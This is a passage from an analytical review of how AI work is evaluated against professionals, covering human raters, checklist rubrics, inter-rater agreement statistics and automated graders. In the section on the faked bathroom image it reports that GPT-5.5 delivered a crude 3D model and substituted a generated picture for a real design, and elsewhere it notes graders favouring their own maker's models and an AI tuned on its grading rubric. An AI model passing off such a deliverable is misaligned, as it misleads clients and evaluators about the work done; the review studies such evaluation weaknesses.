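| 8 | Usable without edits and of average quality |
| 9 | Usable without edits and of superior quality |

A score of 7 or more counts as a success. Unlike the three verdicts in the Remote Labor Index, this scale has an obvious place for work that is acceptable but worse than a typical professional's.

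The raters had no human version, but they could compare the five answers with one another. If four of them include a plan for staff who get locked out of their accounts, a rater can easily notice that the fifth doesn't. The comparison can also inflate the AI's ratings, because a mediocre answer looks better beside one from a small 2023 model.

### Who the raters were

Mertens and colleagues recruited raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for survey participants. They required six months' experience in the occupation, while GDPval required four years. They could verify this experience for only some participants, whose answers were much like everyone else's. Raters also had to confirm that a prompt was realistic and representative, and afterwards that they knew enough to judge the AI's answers.

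The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. They excluded people who failed more than one of four attention checks, contradicted themselves, gave implausible task times or spent hardly any time on the pages. They also excluded people whose ratings barely varied, which catches careless clicking but may also have removed some raters who thought all five answers were fine.

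Some inattention probably remained. About 41% of the ratings in the final data came from people who had failed one attention check. They accepted roughly 60% of answers, the same as people who had failed none, but their ratings showed a smaller gap between old and new models. For each year later a model was released, the odds of acceptance rose by 40% among raters who had failed one check and by 51% among those who had failed none.

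The study doesn't report how long the ratings took. Five answers at the 700-word limit total 3,500 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read, but checking a week's worth of planning would take much longer.

It also doesn't report how often two workers agreed about an answer, so a 60% success rate could mean that 60% of the answers would satisfy nearly any manager, or that every answer would satisfy about 60% of managers.

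### Success rates at three standards

Across all models and tasks, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27.0% scored 9. The headline of Bove (2026), *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, describes AI as "minimally sufficient" most of the time. This is misleading, because only about 10% of answers scored exactly 7, the lowest acceptable score, and more than four in five accepted answers scored 8 or 9.

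These high ratings may be too generous. The study's regression results imply that models from 2023 and 2024, including some very small ones, scored 9 about 22% of the time on a task of typical length, and 8 or 9 about 44% of the time. GPT-4o, one of the better models in that group, won or tied only 12.5% of its comparisons in GDPval. Much of that gap is to be expected, because GDPval required finished files and compared the AI's work with an experienced expert's. But MIT's raters had to judge what was average from memory, and someone with six months in a job may not have seen much of their colleagues' work.

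On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models of each period succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. The paper's first version, from spring 2026, had 17,205 ratings of just over 3,000 tasks and reported a rise from 50% to 65% for tasks of three to four hours. The July estimates imply a rise from about 57% to 69% for tasks of that length, so the new figures are higher partly because they are for shorter tasks and partly because the estimates themselves went up.

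Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase. This is the main evidence for the gradual "rising tide" in the paper's title. METR found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks. The MIT researchers calculate that errors in the reported task lengths could explain the difference only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. Random mistakes in the ratings would also make the decline look more gradual, but raters would have to be wrong more than a third of the time to account for the whole difference.

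Greater leniency about long tasks is harder to rule out. Seven hundred words is not much for a week's work on a leadership programme, but a rater who can't see what a specialist would produce in a week may be satisfied with a well-organised outline. The researchers argue that the word limit, if anything, should have hurt the AI on long tasks and made the curve steeper, but this is true only if raters notice what is missing.

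### The forecast to 2030

The forecast extends the trend among the best models. In the researchers' equation, the odds of success grow by about half each year for tasks of any length. A 60% success rate in the spring of 2024 means odds of 1.5 to 1. By the start of 2030 these would have grown about tenfold, to 15 to 1, which is a success rate of 94%. The table gives the range across tasks of different lengths:

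| Standard | All 41 models so far | Best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| At least average quality (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Superior quality (9) | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The first version had forecast 80% to 95% by 2029 for minimally sufficient work.

Both forecasts assume that progress continues at its recent pace. Mertens and colleagues call theirs an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. The forecast would be too low if progress sped up. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the ratings can't show whether 2026 models kept to the trend. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers very different work, the top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

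The forecast also relies on the raters' standards, so its 94% would include any faulty answers they miss. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against treating the success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate. The prompt gave the AI all the information it needed, and an employer may find that information difficult or expensive to supply.

### UpBench: paid jobs and checklists

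*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 jobs that clients had posted on Upwork and paid for. The researchers chose simple jobs to give AI a reasonable chance. Upwork reports that 90% of the budgets were between $10 and $200. Such jobs make up less than 6% of the value of work on the platform, according to *Upwork's New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* (Rabinovich, 2025).

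For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The instructions ruled out subjective criteria such as "professional quality", and each criterion had to take no more than a minute or two to check. A freelancer then marked every criterion as a pass or a fail, or skipped it if it didn't apply or they lacked the skills to judge it. A job counted as completed only if every critical and important criterion passed.

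All the freelancers had a 100% job success score on Upwork and one of its top badges. The paper's acknowledgments name eight of them, a small group for work that includes accounting, civil engineering and translation. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each round of review and feedback, according to VentureBeat.

Yi and colleagues say that the freelancers did not see the work the client had originally paid for, but some rubrics seem to describe one particular deliverable. In one of the sample jobs that Upwork published, a client wants a 500-word medical blog post and promises to supply the topic later. The rubric requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" and three mentions of a named doctor. According to the rubric, the post also "contains 621 words". An attachment may have supplied the title, but the word count seems to describe a finished article.

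The AI seems to have received the rubric with the job, so it could have copied the title from it, but a better title would have failed. Even with the human version hidden, graders still judge the AI's work by one person's choices if someone has written those choices into the rubric.

### Results before and after feedback

When the AI failed a job, the grader usually explained what was wrong and let it try again. Yi and colleagues report these results:

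| Model | Completed alone | Completed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Upwork announced that human help had raised completion rates by up to 70%. That figure is GPT-5's relative improvement, or 14 percentage points. Claude's completion rate in data science rose 29 points, from 64% to 93%, but there were only 14 such jobs, so it went from 9 completed to 13.

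The first-attempt scores partly reflect the agents' lack of web access. One sample job requires a list of banks from a website, and another requires the contact details of marketing managers at US companies, all of which a freelancer would have looked up online.

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they never let the AI retry the same jobs without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the later improvement came from the feedback. GPT-5 passed 19.6% of jobs on its first attempt and 19.0% of those it retried with feedback. If every job had been equally difficult, a second attempt without feedback would have done about as well. The failed jobs were probably harder than average, so the feedback may have helped.

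Grading mistakes could also account for some of the gain. Only failed jobs got a second attempt and a second grading, which could reverse mistaken rejections but not mistaken passes. The completion rate would therefore tend to rise even if the AI's work had not improved.

UpBench gives no figures for agreement between graders. Graders can agree closely on simple criteria, and those using checklists in the Multimodal Knowledge Agents study were nearly unanimous. But when a job must pass every required criterion, even rare mistakes add up. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, nearly one in five flawless deliverables with ten required criteria will fail (1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%).

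The rubrics can also be too generous. Rabinovich notes that they leave out tone and style, so a completed job may fall short of what a professional would deliver. The Remote Labor Index dropped its detailed rubrics for a similar reason. UpBench's completion rate could therefore be higher or lower than the share of jobs that clients would accept.

### What a human version would add

One of the MIT prompts is for a live training session on a new login system, including a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. Mertens and colleagues give a good and a bad example answer in an appendix. The bad one has headings for the guide and the quiz with nothing useful under them. The good one includes an instruction for the trainer to send out links to a guide and a quiz, but contains neither. That may be acceptable if the task is only to write a plan. But if a human trainer's version had included five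 quiz questions, a rater would have seen immediately that the AI had left them out.

A checklist can do the same job if its author thought to include the quiz, but it is less help in judging how good the work should be. Another MIT prompt asks for a weekend staff schedule at a 150-room hotel, with a limit of 760 working hours. The shifts total 514 hours in the good answer and 402 in the bad one, both within the limit. Someone who has managed hotels for years may know whether 402 hours are enough to clean the rooms and staff the front desk. A less experienced rater would learn a lot from seeing a real manager's schedule for the same weekend.

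Leaving out the human version also has advantages. Unlike GDPval's scores, MIT's success rates don't depend on one professional's attempt at each task. Omitting that attempt made it practical to study thousands of tasks. By the raters' time estimates, people would have needed nearly 130,000 hours to answer all 12,078 prompts.

The rater's position is also closer to that of a manager, who sees only the AI's report. But the manager knows the company and will be held responsible for the report's mistakes, and so has reason to read it more carefully than a survey participant would.

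Neither MIT nor Upwork graded the same work with and without a human version, so it is uncertain whether including one would raise or lower scores. Without one, raters who overlook omissions will be too generous. But raters may also expect more than a real professional would deliver, and a human version can correct that, as it was meant to in the Remote Labor Index. An evaluator could measure the effect by giving the human version to a random half of the graders.

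A cheaper option would be to include some human work without telling the raters. MIT's raters did not know that the answers came from AI, so the researchers could have replaced one answer in five with a worker's for a sample of the prompts. That would have given a human success rate to compare with the best models' rate of just over 70%.

Upwork could do something similar, because a client had paid for a human deliverable in all 322 jobs. It kept that work from the graders partly for privacy reasons. If the freelancers and clients gave permission, graders could score this work with the same rubrics, which would show how often work that satisfied a client counts as completed.

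## Blind comparisons within one profession: scientists, audiologists and software maintainers

An evaluation that covers 44 occupations can include only a few tasks from each, and its grading questions have to suit all of them. GDPval, for example, has only five public tasks for lawyers. Researchers who study one profession can ask whether an audiologist interpreted a hearing test correctly, or whether a scientific paper really has the flaw a reviewer claims. They can also have two people grade the same work and report agreement on each question, which neither the MIT nor the Upwork researchers did. However, a result for audiologists is weak evidence about accountants.

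Three studies from 2026 had scientists, audiologists and maintainers of open-source software compare AI and human work. Only the scientists were told whether they were judging a human's work or an AI's.

### Scientists grading peer reviews

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists grade peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the ones the journals had received before publication. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any code and supplementary files. The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, which the scientists spent 469 hours grading, or about seven minutes per grade.

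The last column below is the share of criticisms that scientists rated correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The top-rated human is whichever of a paper's human reviewers the grader thought best:

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
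| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is partly due to the instructions. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms and to leave out minor ones. Human reviewers could write as many as they liked, and averaged about nine. The limit raises the AI's percentage relative to the humans', because a human who adds ten small corrections to five serious objections lowers their percentage, though Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI. The top-rated human made about five criticisms per review that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 made fewer than two and a half.

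The scientists also judged each review as a whole. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time, so they preferred the human's slightly more than half the time. The grading sheets labelled the AI reviewers as AI, which may have influenced these verdicts in either direction.

### Why kappa is 0.12 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.81

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist graded every criticism independently. This is how their verdicts on correctness compare:

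| | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists say correct | 470 | 273 |
| Both say incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| They disagree | 87 | 42 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Chance that the other scientist confirms an "incorrect" | 20% | 54% |

AC1, devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, corrects for luck as kappa does, but estimates luck differently. Let p be the share of all verdicts that are "correct", which is 90.4% for the human criticisms. Then

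chance agreement for kappa ≈ p² + (1 − p)² ≈ 83%

chance agreement for AC1 = 2p(1 − p) ≈ 17%

Observed agreement of 84.7% is barely above kappa's chance level, so kappa is close to zero.

Gwet reasons that graders agree by luck only when they guess, and that someone guessing between two verdicts picks each about half the time. If everyone guessed at everything, half of the verdicts would be "correct", so a split further from even implies less guessing. Gwet's formula estimates the share of guesses as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of "correct" verdicts. That gives 35% here, and since two guesses match half the time, luck accounts for 17% agreement. AC1 is then (0.847 − 0.174) / (1 − 0.174), or 0.81.

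This reasoning fails if graders approve things out of habit. Two people who each marked a random 90.4% of the human criticisms correct, without reading them, would have an AC1 of 0.79, almost the same as the scientists' 0.81.

AC1 is therefore useful mainly to someone who wants to know how often a second scientist would back up a typical verdict, and plain percent agreement answers that more simply. Kappa is better for finding out whether graders can pick out the incorrect criticisms, which is what a comparison of correctness rates depends on. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because nearly all the verdicts are the same, and on that basis they describe agreement on correctness as almost perfect. But when one scientist called a human criticism incorrect, the other confirmed it only 20% of the time, about twice as often as luck would produce. (With only 11 shared verdicts of "incorrect", that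 20% is itself imprecise.)

Going by single verdicts, scientists judged about 10% of the human criticisms and 14% of the AI's to be incorrect. The two scientists agreed that a criticism was incorrect for only 2% of the human ones but 7% of the AI's. So the AI reviewers may be further behind on correctness than the single verdicts suggest.

AI mistakes were probably easier to confirm than human ones. For example, one criticism in a Claude Opus 4.5 review was that a paper on air pollution had ignored a known bias in its data, and a scientist cited the lines where the authors had corrected for it. Human criticisms are often suggestions or questions, such as whether the authors would recommend a certain method, and it is unclear what would make a question incorrect. Scientists also had to choose "not correct" if they had even slight doubt, and people differ in how easily they doubt. Both scientists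 knew which reviews came from AI and may have checked those more closely.

The scientists rated significance on three levels and agreed about 60% of the time for both kinds of review, with a kappa of 0.34 for human criticisms and 0.22 for the AI's. Their most common written complaint was that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not releasing enough material to reproduce the result, but a scientist noted that CERN keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. A generalist would probably have found the criticism convincing. Even a matched expert can lack the expertise to judge a criticism. One wrote beside several AI criticisms that they were no expert in the analysis but that the point seemed reasonable.

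### Audiologists and a rubric the AI had practised on

Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, compared a system based on GPT-5 with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. Another AI model played the patient. It described symptoms in everyday language and gave a test result only if asked for that test by name. On each case, the AI and one human audiologist each held a separate text consultation of up to 30 turns.

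Four audiologists scored the transcripts without knowing which were the AI's, and each transcript was scored by two of them. Their rubric had 21 items. Fourteen were ratings on a scale, covering tasks such as taking a history, explaining results and planning treatment, and seven were yes-or-no questions, mostly about safety.

The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the humans, and scored higher on all 58 cases. It was significantly ahead on every item except avoiding made-up information. Its biggest leads were in giving patients a plan they could follow (1.92 points) and involving them in decisions (1.72).

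Li and colleagues measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the consultations rather than between raters. It was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two. The raters agreed more on which consultations were better than on what scores to give them. One rater gave the human consultations 3.62 on average, while another gave the AI's only 3.74, so a score of 3.7 means little unless we know who gave it. But when the same rater scored both consultations on a case, the AI's scored higher 107 times out of 115.

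The size of the lead is less certain, because it ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points across individual raters. The rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese cases, which partly explains why the AI's lead was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English. Without that rater, the Chinese lead falls to about 1.3 points. As with the strict obstetrician, we can't tell whether this rater was too harsh or noticed more than the others.

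The raters agreed least on the yes-or-no items, where the ICC ranged from 0.02 to 0.33. Li and colleagues point out that several of these items nearly always got a "yes", which can make the ICC low even when raters mostly agree. That is a good explanation for the item on follow-up care, where pairs of raters agreed at least 83% of the time, but not for the item on whether the audiologist handled escalation appropriately, for instance by referring a patient urgently. On that item, the AI got a "yes" 78% of the time and the humans 53%, so the answers varied considerably, yet the ICC was only 0.21.

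A more serious problem is that the developers built the AI with the same rubric the raters used, while the human audiologists never saw it. During development, the AI held two consultations on each of 73 training cases. An automated evaluator scored them on the rubric's 21 items and drew lessons from the results, which the developers' system condensed into 19 rules. These include checking that the patient has understood and acknowledging emotions, both of which earn credit under the rubric.

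Blinding does not solve this, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because blinded raters still award points for what the rubric lists. In their own tests, the automated evaluator found that the rules raised GPT-5's score by roughly 0.65 points for history-taking and 0.94 for communication. Human raters put the AI's lead at 1.23 and 1.53 points, so if the rules raised their ratings by the same amounts, the AI would still have led by about 0.6 points on each measure without them. However, the researchers never checked the evaluator against human ratings. Some of the gain is also real improvement, since a good audiologist checks that patients understand. A fairer comparison would give the human audiologists the rubric too, or have raters use one that the developers had not seen.

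High scores on the rubric also don't show that the rules are safe. Li and colleagues warn that clinicians would have to revise several of them before anyone used the system with patients. One rule discourages further urgent referral once a specialist has looked at a sudden symptom, with no exception for a patient who gets worse. Yet both raters faulted the AI's escalation in only 1 case, compared with 17 for the humans. The dangerous situation may never have come up in the 58 cases, or the raters may have missed it.

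A typed conversation with a simulated patient also suits an AI better than an audiologist who normally sees people in person. Three of the researchers work for a hearing-technology company and a fourth is an intern there, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the study.

### Maintainers reviewing patches

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide which proposed changes, or patches, to add to its code. Contributors usually submit patches as pull requests (PRs). SWE-bench Verified, a well-known AI benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from such projects and uses automated tests to check whether an AI's patch resolves each one. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed AI patches as they would real submissions. In an earlier, smaller study (2025), METR's own staff reviewed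 the code.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 original human-written patches for the same set of issues. METR did not tell them which patches were AI-written, though they may have guessed from the style or recognised code already in their project. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%). METR gives no single total for the AI, but its averages imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They rejected the others for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the problem. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure may be quite different for current models.

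The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human patches, all of which had already been accepted in real life. METR's main explanation is that the last step to acceptance is partly a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being acceptable. They also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on each new patch, and many of the issues were old. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that patches like these often come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, so a maintainer who sees only the final patch may not know why it was written that way.

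Those exchanges also gave the human patches an advantage, because their writers could respond to feedback while the AI had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a comparison of humans and AI under equal conditions.

To allow for maintainers being too strict, METR divides the AI's acceptance rate by the human one. With 38% for the AI, this gives 38 / 68, or 56%, hence its conclusion that roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged. The calculation treats all 15 rejections of human patches as false rejections, and it leaves out false acceptances. If maintainers also accepted 10% of bad patches, the share of good ones would be

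(0.38 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 48%

The human rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. It could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted AI figure between about 48% and 70%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The automated tests also reject some valid solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes some that fail because a test expects a function with a particular name. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. When maintainers checked a small sample of these patches, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

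A maintainer's acceptance doesn't prove that a patch works, either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 AI patches that maintainers had merged into real projects. Their odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times those of human patches in the same projects, and little at the time of merging indicated which ones would need one.

### What professionals agree on

Professionals seem to agree more on which work is better than on whether it is good enough. The audiologists ranked consultations similarly but gave them very different scores, and the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches despite finding most of them close to acceptable. Peer review has the same problem. In two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, separate committees judged the same submissions, and Kim and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other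 accepted.

This is a reason to have the same person grade both the AI's work and the human's, as GDPval does, because a strict grader will usually be strict with both. Graders still won't agree much if the two are close in quality, and GDPval's graders agreed only 70.8% of the time. In the audiology study, the gap was large enough for nearly every rater to see.

Professionals also seem to agree more readily on mistakes they can point to. Two scientists can look up the line where a paper addresses an AI's criticism, but they have to judge for themselves how much a valid criticism matters. A yes-or-no question is still hard to agree on if the answer depends on judgment, as it did when the audiologists had to decide whether a patient needed urgent referral.

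## Automated graders checked against professionals

Grading by professionals is slow and expensive. OpenAI needed 1,980 comparisons of over an hour each to score one model on GDPval's public tasks, which is about a year of full-time work. The conference version of *GDPval* gives minimum pay of $40 an hour, so grading one model cost at least $79,000. The Remote Labor Index takes less time because its graders take 11 minutes per project, but with two or three graders for each of 240 projects, that is still 90 to 140 hours per agent. Scale Labs, which runs the grading, says the time and expense make it hard to test new agents often.

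An automated grader is much faster and cheaper than a human expert. To check one, evaluators usually give it work that several experts have already graded. They compare how often the grader agrees with an expert to how often two experts agree with each other. If the two rates are close, they treat the grader as a reasonable stand-in for an expert, although a poor grader can also do well on this test.

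### OpenAI's grader for GDPval

OpenAI based its automated grader on GPT-5 and trained it to compare two deliverables the way its experts did. The grader gets the request, the source files, both deliverables and a rubric. An expert in rubric writing drafted each rubric, and someone from the task writer's occupation reviewed it. A model then suggested improvements, which an expert checked.

*GDPval* reports that its automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 59% agreement on this work if the grader assigned wins and losses at the same rates as the experts. Agreement was therefore about 7 points above chance for the grader and about 12 points above chance for the experts, so the five-point gap understates how far the grader falls short of an expert.

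A rule that always prefers the human's deliverable would probably have agreed with experts more often than the automated grader, which agreed 65.7% of the time. For the five models in the earlier table of chance agreement, experts preferred the AI's work or called a tie 33% of the time on average, so the rule would have matched their verdicts at least 67% of the time. Including the other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, would put the rule behind the grader only if they had done about as well as GPT-5, which is unlikely given how often their files were missing. The rule is useless for grading because it gives every model the same score, so a 65.7% agreement rate is weak evidence that a grader can distinguish good AI work from bad.

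The grader did worst on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI's researchers point to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Strong work is also harder to judge, but that can't fully explain the result, because the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement on models from other companies, and one of those, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score of all. This is a serious weakness in a tool that OpenAI might use to compare its models with its competitors'.

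OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the automated grader couldn't judge them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python code, and struggled with sounds other than speech. The exclusions included three of the five tasks for software developers. The grader also lacked some of the fonts used in the human deliverables, so it may have received messier versions of them than the experts did.

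### Agreement with experts and accuracy

When experts make mistakes, an automated grader can agree with them more often than they agree with each other, so the experts' agreement with each other is too low a ceiling for the grader, though researchers often treat it as one. In the simple model used earlier for GDPval, each expert independently picks the worse deliverable 18% of the time, and two experts agree 70.8% of the time. A grader that was always right would agree with each expert 82% of the time.

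In the same model, a grader that agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time would be wrong about 26% of the time if its mistakes were independent of theirs. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the experts, it would be wrong more often.

A grader can also agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without any evidence that it is accurate. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of research reports written by AI. GPT-5.5 matched an individual expert's verdict 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The researchers conclude that the AI follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does. With only ten pairs of reports, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Even if the result holds up, the experts' consensus could be wrong.

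In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI graders marked the same 15 answers. All of them agreed where the marking rules specified how to judge an answer. Where the rules left room for interpretation, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and nearly all the AI graders matched the majority. An evaluator who picks the AI grader that agrees most with the examiners will therefore also pick the majority's reading, although nobody has shown that the dissenting examiner was wrong.

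An automated grader can also appear to match experts because the experts themselves disagree widely. *BenGER* (2026), a study of answers to German law problems, found that an AI grader's marks were on average only 0.01 points from the human reviewers' mean, but the highest and lowest human marks for the same answer were on average 23.9 points apart. A grader could mark one answer ten points too high and the next ten points too low and still fall within the usual range of human marks.

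### The Remote Labor Index's automated grader

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues ruled out automated grading for the Remote Labor Index because judging a project often requires complex computer use and learning on the job. But in July 2026, the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to grade the projects. The agent opens both the AI's and the human's deliverables in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

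The Center first tuned this grader on four older models: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human graders had accepted 3.3% of their projects. The Center adjusted a single threshold for passing until the automated grader accepted about 3% too, then used the same threshold for two newer models:

| Models | Accepted by human graders | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
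| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The automated grader passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the humans did. If the gap arose because the human graders were too strict, they wrongly rejected at least 28 of the 240 projects, or 12%. The researchers' 2025 audit put the upper limit for such errors at 5.8%, though it covered weaker agents.

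The Center adjusted the threshold to produce the close match on the older models, so the match isn't good evidence that the grader worked. A grader that accepted entirely the wrong projects could also have matched the 3.3%. The Center would have had to compare individual verdicts to find out whether the grader accepted the right projects, but it reports only totals.

### The faked bathroom image

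One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what an automated grader can miss. A client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the images from it, so that they show the same room with the same proportions.

GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model, but it was a crude, misshapen block with no surface materials. Its picture of the bathroom looked good only because it came from an image generator rather than the 3D model, so the client would have received a picture of a room that nobody had designed.

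A grader who sees only the picture has no obvious reason to reject it. The Center for AI Safety says that catching the fake requires opening the 3D project and inspecting its geometry. The automated grader was supposed to do this, but AI agents are still weak at operating professional software, and a grader that can't use it has to rely on what it can see. The Center presents the case as an illustration and doesn't report the automated grader's verdict on it.

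### Why tuning on weaker models failed

Suppose an automated grader accepts all the good work, along with a share f of the bad work. If g is the share of work that is good, then

measured acceptance rate = g + (1 − g) × f

If the human verdicts are correct, the grader accepted about 12% of the bad projects from GPT-5.5 and 11% of those from Opus 4.8. For the four older models, the rate can't have been much more than 3%, even if every project the grader accepted was bad. The grader was therefore at least three times as likely to accept bad work from the two newer models, although the Center had not changed the grader.

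The likely reason is that the bad work had changed. Many of the 2025 failures, such as corrupt files and truncated videos, were easy to reject without knowing anything about architecture or animation. Newer models make fewer of these errors, so more of their failures resemble the bathroom project, which looked presentable but had a defect that took skill to find. A threshold tuned on the older models' work separates obviously broken work from everything else, but a grader now needs to separate good work from work with subtler defects.

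The Center's new setup, in which a second AI agent criticised each deliverable before submission, may have made this worse. The critic would have removed many of the faults that an AI can detect. If the automated grader tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the critic, it would probably have missed many of those that remained. The Center doesn't discuss this possibility, which it could test by comparing the grader's errors on work produced with and without the critic.

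*BenGER*, the German law study, found a similar problem when the source of the work changed. It used a statistical test of whether an AI could replace a human grader. When compared with a single expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by AI. The correlation between its marks and the human marks for reaching the right result fell from 0.76 on the human answers to 0.62 on the AI answers. A grader that works well on law students' answers may be unreliable on AI answers to the same questions.

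### Near-unanimity on a checklist

Agreement was much higher in *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that presented the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark. The benchmark has 200 professional tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, maps and photographs. In one task, a workforce planner has to trace staff moves between 15 departments in two charts and produce a spreadsheet that ranks them. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks and the rubrics, which average 71 criteria.

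Three experts independently graded one AI deliverable for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had made it. Any two experts agreed on individual criteria 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agreed with them 96.2% of the time. About 69% of the verdicts were passes, so chance alone would have produced 58% agreement. Correcting for this gives the automated grader a kappa of 0.91, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for GDPval's human graders.

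These experts had an easier question than GDPval's, so they were not necessarily better graders. Singh and colleagues expected near-unanimity because their criteria are factual checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated range. Each criterion includes the expected answer, so a grader only needs to find the corresponding figure in the deliverable. The automated grader did this without the task's input files. The professional who wrote the rubric had already made the difficult judgments, such as what the right answer is and how much it matters. If that professional got a figure wrong, the graders could agree perfectly while marking the correct figure as an error.

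The choice of criteria may also have helped. The researchers used only the higher-weighted ones to focus on substance, and they warn that the result may not hold for minor formatting checks.

A rubric written for the specific task seems to raise agreement between automated and human graders more than anything else, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers. But the review also argues that agreement isn't enough, because anyone grading a legal answer has to apply a stated standard and justify the grade.

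Even with such clear criteria, the automated grader was far less reliable than the experts, with a disagreement rate of 3.8%, 19 times theirs. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. Sometimes it gave credit for a correct value in the deliverable even though the AI had settled on a different answer. It also rejected equivalent wording that experts accepted, and misjudged interactive files because it read their code without running them.

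As with UpBench's checklists, small grading errors add up if a deliverable has to meet every criterion. A grader that wrongly failed 2.1% of criteria at random would fail 78% of flawless deliverables with 71 criteria. Singh and colleagues therefore report the weighted share of criteria met instead of the share of perfect deliverables. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 73.3%, but that score doesn't measure how many of its deliverables a client would accept. Some of the criteria it missed could be trivial, but they could also include the one figure the client needed.

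The rubrics may also give little weight to how the work looks. Singh and colleagues ran their grader on GDPval's public tasks, using OpenAI's published rubrics. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.1% with a tool for viewing images and 88.2% without it. They conclude that GDPval's tasks don't require much vision, because the important information is in text and spreadsheets. But without the tool, the model also couldn't look at its own pages before submitting them. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to inspect its pages and made some other changes, human graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. So either Gemini's layouts were no worse without the tool, or the rubrics gave little weight to the difference.

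### Ranking models and measuring how good they are

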